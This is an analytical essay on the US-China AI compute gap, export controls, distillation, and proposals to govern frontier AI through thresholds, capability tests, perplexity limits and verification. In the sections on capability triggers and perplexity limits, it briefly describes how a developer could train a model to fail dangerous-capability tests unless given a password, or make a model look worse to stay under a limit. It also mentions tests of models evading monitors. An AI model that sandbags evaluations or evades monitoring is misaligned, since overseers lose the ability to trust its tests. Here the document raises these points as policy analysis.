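Chinese factories make few AI chips compared with Nvidia's suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites lower figures for 2026, with Huawei making the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, against 6.89 million on the American side.

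Foreign sources of computing power have probably been more important than domestic ones. According to a South China Morning Post report relayed by ServerNews, the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad in 2026 is equivalent to one million H100s. If a B300 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, that is roughly three to seven times Huawei's output for the year in Feith's figures. Before the November rule, rented capacity was due to reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027.

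Smuggling is harder to measure. Nanos and his co-authors at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would power about a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the server, network and cooling.

Nanos and colleagues' public evidence for large-scale smuggling comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it first shipped the product. The category also includes ordinary servers. But the servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.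 At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would use well under the estimated total of 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on trade in earlier years and on their firm's private sources, so the evidence for large-scale smuggling is much stronger than the evidence for the total.

### Rhodium's scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group, a research firm, has projected how much policy could change the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

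In its transactional scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the government stops smuggling and unlicensed rentals and withdraws the H200 licences. Both scenarios assume that the government closes the unregulated routes, since it couldn't otherwise bargain over access or deny it.

| Scenario | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
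|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two scenarios is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

Strict enforcement doubles the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. Under the earlier lag formula, if the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, this adds about two and a half months to China's lag when efficiency improves tenfold a year, and about four months when it improves threefold. That is a modest gain for a policy that cuts off a country's main supply of advanced chips, but it would matter a great deal if the next few months of AI progress were unusually important.

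The ratio compares whole countries, but a frontier model comes from one company, so China could offset part of its shortage by concentrating chips in one or two laboratories while American companies compete for theirs. The national total is a better guide to how many people and businesses can use AI than to how capable a model one company can build.

### DeepSeek's famous training run

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes V3 as the best open pre-trained model of its time and says it used a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3. R1 then matched OpenAI's o1. Opponents of chip controls argued that frontier AI no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*.

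Part of V3's saving came from its design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, whereas the largest Llama 3 uses all 405 billion. DeepSeek also compressed the data that the model keeps in memory as it reads, and trained the model to predict several tokens at once. DeepSeek also had to work around the export controls. The H800's links to other chips were slow, so the engineers reserved part of each chip to manage that traffic, which left less of it for calculation.

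The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report said that training V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The number of hours is credible. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of V3's size on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the chips would have run at about a third of their top speed, which is ordinary for a large run.

The $5.6 million covered pre-training, an extension that let the model handle longer texts, and V3's own post-training. The report said the figure left out earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. It also left out salaries and, because the run was priced as if DeepSeek had rented its chips, the purchase of the 2,048 chips in the cluster. DeepSeek later put the additional cost of training R1, a separate project, at $294,000.

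The costs missing from DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million are probably much larger than the figure itself. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training final models or serving customers. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. A company repeating the training run from the published method might spend about $5.6 million on compute, but DeepSeek could not have developed the method for that amount.

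Another reason V3 is weak evidence against chip controls is that DeepSeek trained it on American chips. IFP says the great majority of the company's chips were H800s and H20s that Nvidia had sold legally. DeepSeek's chief executive has said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

### Kimi K3 and the size of the gap

Eighteen months after R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot, came close to the frontier with Kimi K3, which it announced on July 16, 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026) calls it the largest open model ever released and reports Moonshot's claim that it performs close to Anthropic's Fable 5. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, judged it the best open-weight model and probably the most capable model from China.

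K3 shows what a Chinese laboratory can do with a large supply of foreign chips. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia capacity from data centres outside China, and that capacity was vital to K3's training. The model is therefore weak evidence of how Moonshot would perform with Chinese chips alone.

The gap between Chinese and American AI models has shrunk on test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

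These percentages exaggerate how close the models are when scores approach the maximum. If an American model scores 96% on a test and a Chinese one scores 93%, the gap is about 3%, but the Chinese model makes 1.75 times as many mistakes. A government also can't work out from a percentage how long it has before a rival catches up.

In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that Chinese models were about three to six months behind and might fall nine months behind if American companies stopped distillation completely. News of the estimate came out in late November, just after the rule on rented chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, put the nine months in a headline that also named export controls as a cause. But the researchers made their estimate before the rule existed, and the nine-month figure assumed only an end to distillation. If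 the rule also works, nine months may be too low.

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. The Business Times reports that American safeguards against distillation were partly to blame, and that the new limits on computing power could delay the release until 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets this model match others with two to three trillion.

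### Four explanations for a small gap

With a compute ratio of 6, the lag formula gives a gap of about seven months if efficiency improves tenfold a year and eleven months if it improves threefold. DeepSeek's researchers estimate that the actual gap is three to six months, so Chinese companies seem to be doing somewhat better than their country's computing power would predict. Without foreign chips, the ratio would be far higher than 6. The possible explanations for the smaller gap lead to different predictions about what will happen as Washington tightens the rules.

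| Main reason for the small gap | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Efficient methods | The gap stays small even after distillation and foreign rentals stop |
| Leaked or rented compute | Companies that relied on foreign chips fall behind from about mid-2027, and those with enough chips at home do not |
| Distillation | Delays begin soon after the American safeguards of September 2026, and Chinese models do worse on unfamiliar tasks than on popular tests |
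| Chips bought before the rules | The gap widens steadily as the old chips age, whatever happens to rentals |

Old chips explain DeepSeek-V3 better than they explain Kimi K3. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of computing power from Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months. At that rate the stock grows twelvefold in three years, so if a company bought H800s in October 2023, their share of that stock would now be a twelfth of what it was. Huawei's stockpiles have lasted longer because it used them to make new chips. IFP reports that Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In 2025, IFP thought these would be enough for about one million of Huawei's best AI chips.

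The efficiency gains are real, but they can keep the gap small only if American companies don't use the same methods. DeepSeek published most of the methods behind V3, so its rivals could read about them. Epoch AI also sees V3 as part of a general trend in which models become about three times cheaper to develop each year, rather than as a Chinese exception. Comparing the training compute of Chinese and American models released at the same time with similar abilities would be a better test, but Moonshot, Anthropic and others keep the necessary figures secret.

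Chinese developers clearly value distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents and other Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to offset the shortage of chips. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026). This shows that Moonshot found the outputs useful, but not how many months they saved.

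The timing of any slip in Chinese models would be better evidence of its cause. OpenAI and Anthropic began enforcing their rules against distillation much more strictly in September 2026, while existing foreign data centres can serve Chinese customers until mid-February 2027. If Chinese models slip before then, the stricter enforcement is the more likely cause. If they slip mainly in the second half of 2027, and Moonshot slips more than companies with chips in China, lost computing power is the better explanation. Timing can't fully separate the two causes, because some suppliers cut off Chinese customers as soon as the rule appeared. Companies may also blame whichever restriction they most want Washington to lift.

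Testers could learn more by giving the models questions that no developer has seen. A model that had mainly imitated an American one should do noticeably worse on these than on well-known benchmarks. The questions would need to come from outside mathematics and programming, because distillation works unusually well in those fields.

If American companies slowed down, the effect on China would depend on where Chinese AI capability comes from. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate domestic sources from American ones, which include smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and training tasks bought from American suppliers. A slowdown in the United States would slow China too if most of its capability comes from American models, but China would catch up if it comes mostly from Chinese chips and researchers. They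 think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and is comparatively easy to stop.

### Whether the controls bind

Supporters of the controls judge them by what Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips, rather than by the size of the gap. By that standard, the controls could be working even if the gap is only six months, because without them there might be no gap. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, but Chinese companies' complaints suggest the shortage is real. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. Chinese companies also buy smuggled servers and rent computing power abroad, which they probably wouldn't do if efficiency had made the chips unnecessary.

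A shortage can also leave a laboratory with few chips for experiments or customers, which benchmarks don't measure. China doesn't have enough weaker chips to make up the difference, since Huawei's total output is a few percent of Nvidia's. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argues that chip denial is only a "speed bump" because a finished model can run on weaker chips, but this argument depends on having plenty of them.

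The newest argument for strict controls concerns AI systems that do AI research. A laboratory with twelve times the computing power can run twelve times as many copies of an equally demanding model to do research. Rhodium reports that Anthropic and others who favour strict controls see a window of months in which the American lead in computing power could become decisive. They also argue that the United States can afford to slow its own development for safety only if China slows too.

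Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in export controls. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic was pressing for tighter controls while blaming distillation for the narrowing gap between US and Chinese AI. If distillation is the main cause, tighter chip controls would address the wrong problem, although a company short of chips may have more reason to distil.

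The argument also assumes that more AI researchers produce proportionately more progress, but they may duplicate one another's work or run out of good ideas to test. Barnett found that half of a set of published innovations needed no more than eight chips, which suggests that a smaller laboratory could still discover a good deal.

### The self-reliance argument

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others who favour selling chips to China think AI-driven research is another step in ordinary progress. Their main objection to tighter controls, as Rhodium summarises it, is that the controls would speed up China's development of its own chips and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American ones. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* makes a similar case, though it grants that the controls have "undoubtedly bought time". Nvidia wants the sales, but the argument doesn't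 depend on the company's motives.

There is some evidence that the controls are pushing Chinese companies toward domestic chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who say that companies that had counted on the H200 must change their plans and will move to Chinese chips sooner. Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already run many models. Programmers have also adapted DeepSeek's V4-Pro to run on several of Huawei's systems, and such software gives other companies a reason to buy those systems. Soviet factories learned slowly because they made few chips, so a guaranteed market could help Huawei's suppliers make more chips and learn faster.

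But Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. The supply of advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limits its production, and the United States and its allies restrict both. Even one of the analysts in the Global Times calls the best lithography machines a remaining bottleneck and expects the gap between Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time". The newspaper also reports that China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, increased its capacity by about 10% in a year. That figure covers all kinds of chips and is far below the growth rate of Nvidia's computing power.

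Unrestricted sales might not have kept China dependent on American chips either. Beijing had been pursuing self-reliance in chips for years before the 2022 rule, and it blocked Nvidia's chips even when Washington was willing to allow their sale. Chinese companies would have bought more, as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did when they ordered about $16 billion worth of H20s, but their government could have stopped them later.

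Rhodium's figures allow a test of the argument under assumptions that favor Huang. If strict controls are the only reason Chinese chip production grows quickly, and it would have grown slowly under a deal, the ratio in 2030 is 5 under either policy. Strict controls would still have given the United States a larger lead in 2027. The disadvantage would come after 2030, when China would have a large chip industry of its own and American export rules could deny it little.

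## Controls that do not rest on a fixed amount of compute

Chip controls become less effective as a rival builds its own chip industry, and fixed thresholds weaken as training methods improve. Governments and AI companies have therefore tried or proposed controls that don't depend on a set number of operations. Most stay effective longer than a fixed threshold, but they are harder to measure or take effect later.

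| Control | What triggers it | Who measures | What more efficient methods do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable compute threshold | Training compute above a number that officials revise | The developer | Officials have to keep lowering the number |
| Company trigger | Revenue or research spending | The company and its auditors | Small companies can do more without triggering it |
| Capability trigger | Test results | The developer or outside testers | The trigger stays valid, but more developers need testing |
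| Limit on text prediction | A model's perplexity score | Each developer, so far | Efficient models reach the limit with less compute |
| Order naming a model | A government decision | Officials | Equivalent models appear elsewhere sooner |
| Preparation | Warning that a capability exists | The leading developers | Defenders have less time |

### Moving the number

The EU can change its threshold without passing a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP figure if better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it necessary. The Commission does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, it falls about threefold in six months, so the procedure is quick enough to be useful.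 The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes post-training. These models therefore fall below the American state thresholds even though those laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This gives legislators a good reason to lower those thresholds. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's very largest models may still have exceeded 10^26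 FLOP.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic called the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said that relying on the higher threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible. Outsiders had overestimated Claude's training compute and could not correct the mistake until Anthropic published the figure, which weakens the claim that outsiders can easily check training compute.

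Heim and Koessler would raise a threshold if models just above it turned out to pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brought in so many small developers that oversight became too expensive. The number of covered models is already growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. On those figures, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models a law covers. The true counts may be lower, because forecasters have to estimate the compute of closed models and seem to have overestimated Anthropic's.

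Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. It would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year, which a regulator could manage. But the threshold would rise as the compute needed for a particular capability fell. Suppose the largest run today takes 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^26. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold will be 1.6 × 10^27 in two years. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will by then need 10^24, which is 1,600 times below the moving threshold, compared with 100 times below a threshold fixed at 10^26.

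Raising the compute threshold as the largest models grow helps a regulator find new dangers, which will usually appear first in those models. To track known dangers as they spread to smaller developers, the regulator needs a threshold that falls as algorithms become more efficient. A single threshold can't both rise and fall, so a law with both aims needs two, with different duties attached. Anthropic's proposal is a partial compromise. Its lower threshold would cover more of the capable models, and applying it only to large developers would keep the number of regulated companies small, but a small company with very efficient methods would still not be covered.

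A law could also set its threshold in effective compute, so that a developer with better methods would reach it sooner. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw operations but much harder to measure. The developer would have to train small models with its own method and with a reference method, compare the compute each method needed to reach the same error, and extrapolate to the full run. The result can depend heavily on the size of the test. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold in a small test and 352-fold when they extrapolated to a large run. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would therefore have a reason to choose a small test.

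### Company triggers

California and New York already give large companies heavier duties, but only if the company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company whose models all stay below that number falls outside both laws, however much it earns. A rule based only on the company would drop the compute condition. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting that regulators look at features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research. The duties could then cover everything the company does, including experiments and models it uses only internally.

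Revenue is easy to verify because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, but it is a poor guide to capability. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors could train a frontier model before it had any revenue. A test based on research spending would catch that laboratory, but companies have some freedom in what they count as research, and a regulator would struggle to audit a foreign company.

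Better methods cannot push a leading company below a spending trigger the way they can push its models below 10^26 operations. But they let companies that were always below the trigger achieve more. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's final training run from the published method would cost about $5.6 million, which is below any plausible trigger. A spending trigger is therefore much better suited to imposing duties such as testing and security, which address new dangers, than to stopping old dangers from spreading.

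Laws or voluntary commitments could also limit how much compute a company uses to improve AI capabilities, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* Companies could still use the rest of their compute for safety work and to serve customers. They would have a strong incentive to relabel capabilities research as exempt work, so Westover and Sheffield prefer a definition that covers some harmless work over one that misses work that speeds up AI.

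They also consider it unimportant how the rules classify activities that use very little compute. That seems doubtful, because many of the innovations in Barnett's study needed only a few chips.

### Capability triggers

Under a capability trigger, a developer's duties depend on what its model can do in tests. For example, a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon might need stronger security before anyone outside the company could use it. California's law already relies on such triggers indirectly, because large developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities. The developers set most of the details themselves. The US government plans a classified hacking test that would give officials more control, but the scheme is voluntary.

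A capability trigger applies to any model that shows dangerous capabilities in tests, however little compute went into it, so efficiency gains do not make the trigger outdated. Those gains do increase the number of developers who would have to run the tests. A regulator also has to know that a model exists before it can have the model tested, so a capability trigger still needs a first filter, such as compute, revenue or public rankings.

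Timing is a weakness, because a developer can only test a model that is at least partly trained. By then a thief could steal the weights, and the company's own staff may be using the model. Tests at intervals during training would give earlier warning, but some abilities appear only in post-training or after somebody connects the model to software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Ansari notes that the ability may then depend as much on that software as on the model.

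A model's failure on a test of dangerous capabilities is also weak evidence that it is safe. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, the testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. A user who could make 1,000 attempts might still succeed up to 30 times. An attacker with a valuable target might spend thousands of times as much on inference as the testers can afford. A dishonest developer could train its model to fail the test unless the user typed a password.

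Meanwhile, good tests are becoming harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. Their organisation, METR, rates many tasks by how long they take a skilled person. As models complete longer tasks, METR has to find still longer ones and pay experts to attempt them.

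Outside testers also depend on the company for access and for permission to publish. METR freely stated its broadest conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, since published methods spread quickly, but the redactions leave readers unable to judge the conclusions. A regulator that used such results to impose duties would need access to the full evidence and would have to keep it secret.

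Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more permanent arrangement. The company plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessors have. They would track three measures: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures would show accelerating progress before it appeared in a released model, which tests of finished models cannot do.

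### Limits on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting AI development by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester notes the probability, p, that it gave to the token that actually came next. The average of −ln(p) over the whole text is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call pretraining loss, and

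perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens in a text. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3, or 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gives the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 has a log-perplexity of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

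On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own scores, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main ones. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

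Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the measure on November 30. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

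A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute. If a new method lets a developer reach a perplexity of 0.76 with a tenth of the operations, a limit of 0.76 still applies to the model. The developer can also measure perplexity as soon as pre-training ends, and can use scaling laws to forecast it beforehand, so the limit could take effect earlier than one based on tests of the finished model.

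However, the limits might need frequent revision. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted lines to OpenAI's scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take OpenAI's models more than three years at the older rate and a little over five months at the faster one. Safety researchers would then have to reach each agreed milestone in months to avoid holding up the next model.

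It is also not known which ability will appear at which score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted where on the scale each capability would fall. OpenAI's test uses a small amount of text from its own code, and Toby Ord has suggested that the recent acceleration might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he also observes that scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful.

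### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, focused on that gap between scores and usefulness in his reply on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it measures only the raw model, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

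| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can do but not the most. A perplexity limit also doesn't account for extra reasoning at inference, and neither do the legal compute thresholds.

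A limit would also change what companies do. They could pre-train a smaller model and rely more on reinforcement learning, which may produce less trustworthy behaviour. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, which is that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train. Capability might then jump as soon as the limit rose.

This test is easier to game than most, because a developer trying to stay under a limit needs its model to look worse. The developer could leave some of its best text out of pre-training and use it later, or choose a test text that the model predicts badly. An independent body with a secret test text could prevent the second trick but not the first.

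An independent body would also have to make the scores comparable, since companies divide text into tokens of different lengths. A model with a loss of 1.0 per four-letter token has a loss of 0.25 per letter. A model with a loss of 1.2 per six-letter token has a loss of 0.20 per letter, so it predicts better even though its loss per token is higher. Companies can correct for token length by dividing the total loss by the length of the text. Until they agree to do this on a common text, as Kaplan notes, outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the levels.

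Even when perplexity scores are perfectly comparable, the more accurate model does not always score better, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two words. One always gives the correct word a 51% probability. The other gives it 99% nine times out of ten and 1% the tenth time. The second model has the lower, and therefore better, log-perplexity (0.47 against 0.67), although it is wrong a tenth of the time and the first is never wrong. Large models trained in similar ways will seldom differ this sharply, but a rule that rewards bad scores would give developers a reason to look for such cases.

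Kaplan still wants companies to share their loss figures, but he would base the actual limit on a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check all three. These measures cover much more of what matters, but they bring back the problems of capability triggers, including tests that become less useful as models improve and evidence that companies want to keep secret. Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a limit on loss might affect it sooner than a limit on compute would, so it has a commercial interest in which limit is chosen. But Kaplan's main example uses OpenAI's own data, and a limit on loss alone is hard to defend against that example.

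Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a simpler rule that needs no score. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. An auditor could check the dates fairly easily. The company and the auditor would still have to agree on which models advance the frontier, and a fixed wait would hold back more progress each year if AI systems did more of the research.

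### Orders that name a model

A government can also restrict a particular model, whatever its compute or test scores. Around June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed an export licence requirement that restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models: Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity system behind it. The order forced Anthropic to shut both models down almost overnight, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

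The department withdrew the requirement on June 30. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that this followed a review of national security concerns. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for and fix security weaknesses, report malicious use to the government, and contribute to standards for later models. Access began to return the next day.

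The episode shows that a government can act within days to stop a company from offering a model, as long as the weights are on the company's own servers. Officials did not need to know how much compute had gone into the model, so they could use the same power on an efficient model that falls below every legal compute threshold. The order also gave the government leverage, and Anthropic's commitments may matter more than the interruption.

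The ban on Fable 5 did not stop rivals from keeping answers they had already collected for distillation, or foreign developers from continuing to train models. On July 16, barely two weeks after access returned, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and claimed that it performed close to Fable 5. A longer ban would not have stopped people abroad from downloading K3. As methods improve, comparable models will appear sooner and in more countries, so an order against one American company will delay access to such capabilities for less time.

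The order also affected more people than it targeted. It was aimed at foreign access, but the whole service went offline, perhaps because an internet company cannot easily establish every user's nationality. People who used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems lost access too. Under China's draft export list, companies would at least know in advance which kinds of model need a licence.

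Checking customers and their requests would be more precise than shutting a model down. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI models after training, and found that major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. The government could, for example, require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks do. Identifying customers is easier for training, where a few large customers rent chips for months, than for inference, where huge numbers of customers send small automated requests. Reading those requests also raises serious privacy problems.

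These checks work only when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari found none adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Anyone with open weights can remove safeguards inside the model by fine-tuning it, and can avoid the checks the provider runs outside it by using their own hardware. Efficiency gains make this worse by letting capable models run on cheaper machines that no cloud company controls.

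### Preparation

If controls can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, their value depends on what people do with the delay. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that responsible developers at the frontier could give others time to understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread. Software companies can use a leading model to find and fix flaws before attackers have one as good. DNA suppliers can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, and the operators of power grids and hospitals can disconnect or replace equipment they cannot repair.

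Preparation helps only if defenders finish before others catch up:

time to notice + time to build a defence + time to install it < rival's lag

Suppose a company takes a month to notice that its model can break into a common kind of server, software makers take two months to fix the flaws, and most users take another five to install the fixes, for a total of eight months. By the earlier formula, with efficiency improving tenfold a year, a rival with a sixth of the leader's compute is about seven months behind, so it gets the same capability before the defenders finish. Strict chip controls that cut the rival's compute to a twelfth of the leader's would add about two and a half months, leaving it about nine months behind and giving the defenders enough time. The gap between American and Chinese models seems to be only three to six months, however, so defenders would also have to work faster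 or get access to new models before release.

Defensive gains, such as a repaired server, last even if a rival catches up, whereas the benefit of denying it chips does not. Unlike a threshold or a limit, a repair also protects against developers unknown to regulators. Preparation is much less useful where defence is slow or incomplete. Many machines never receive updates, and vaccines can take years to develop and distribute. DNA screening also needs updating as AI improves. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that suppliers' software could not reliably detect dangerous proteins redesigned by AI tools, and worked with suppliers on fixes that caught many more of these proteins.

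Good preparation would also ease the conflict over where to set a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler list society's ability to cope with attacks among the factors that should determine the threshold. Once software makers have fixed the flaws that a given level of hacking skill can exploit, a regulator has less reason to keep lowering the threshold to cover smaller developers whose models reach that level. It could keep the threshold unchanged, or even raise it, and concentrate on capabilities for which no defence exists yet.

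## How a limit on training could be verified

Defences against some dangerous capabilities may not be ready in time, and governments may then want to stop anyone from training a model that has them. This limit would have to be verified, because a state that obeys it alone falls behind its rivals. Each state will therefore want proof that the others are obeying too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify compliance.

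### What inspectors would have to find

Suppose states agree on a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100. To break the cap in 90 days, a state would need

10^25 / (4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 3,200 chips

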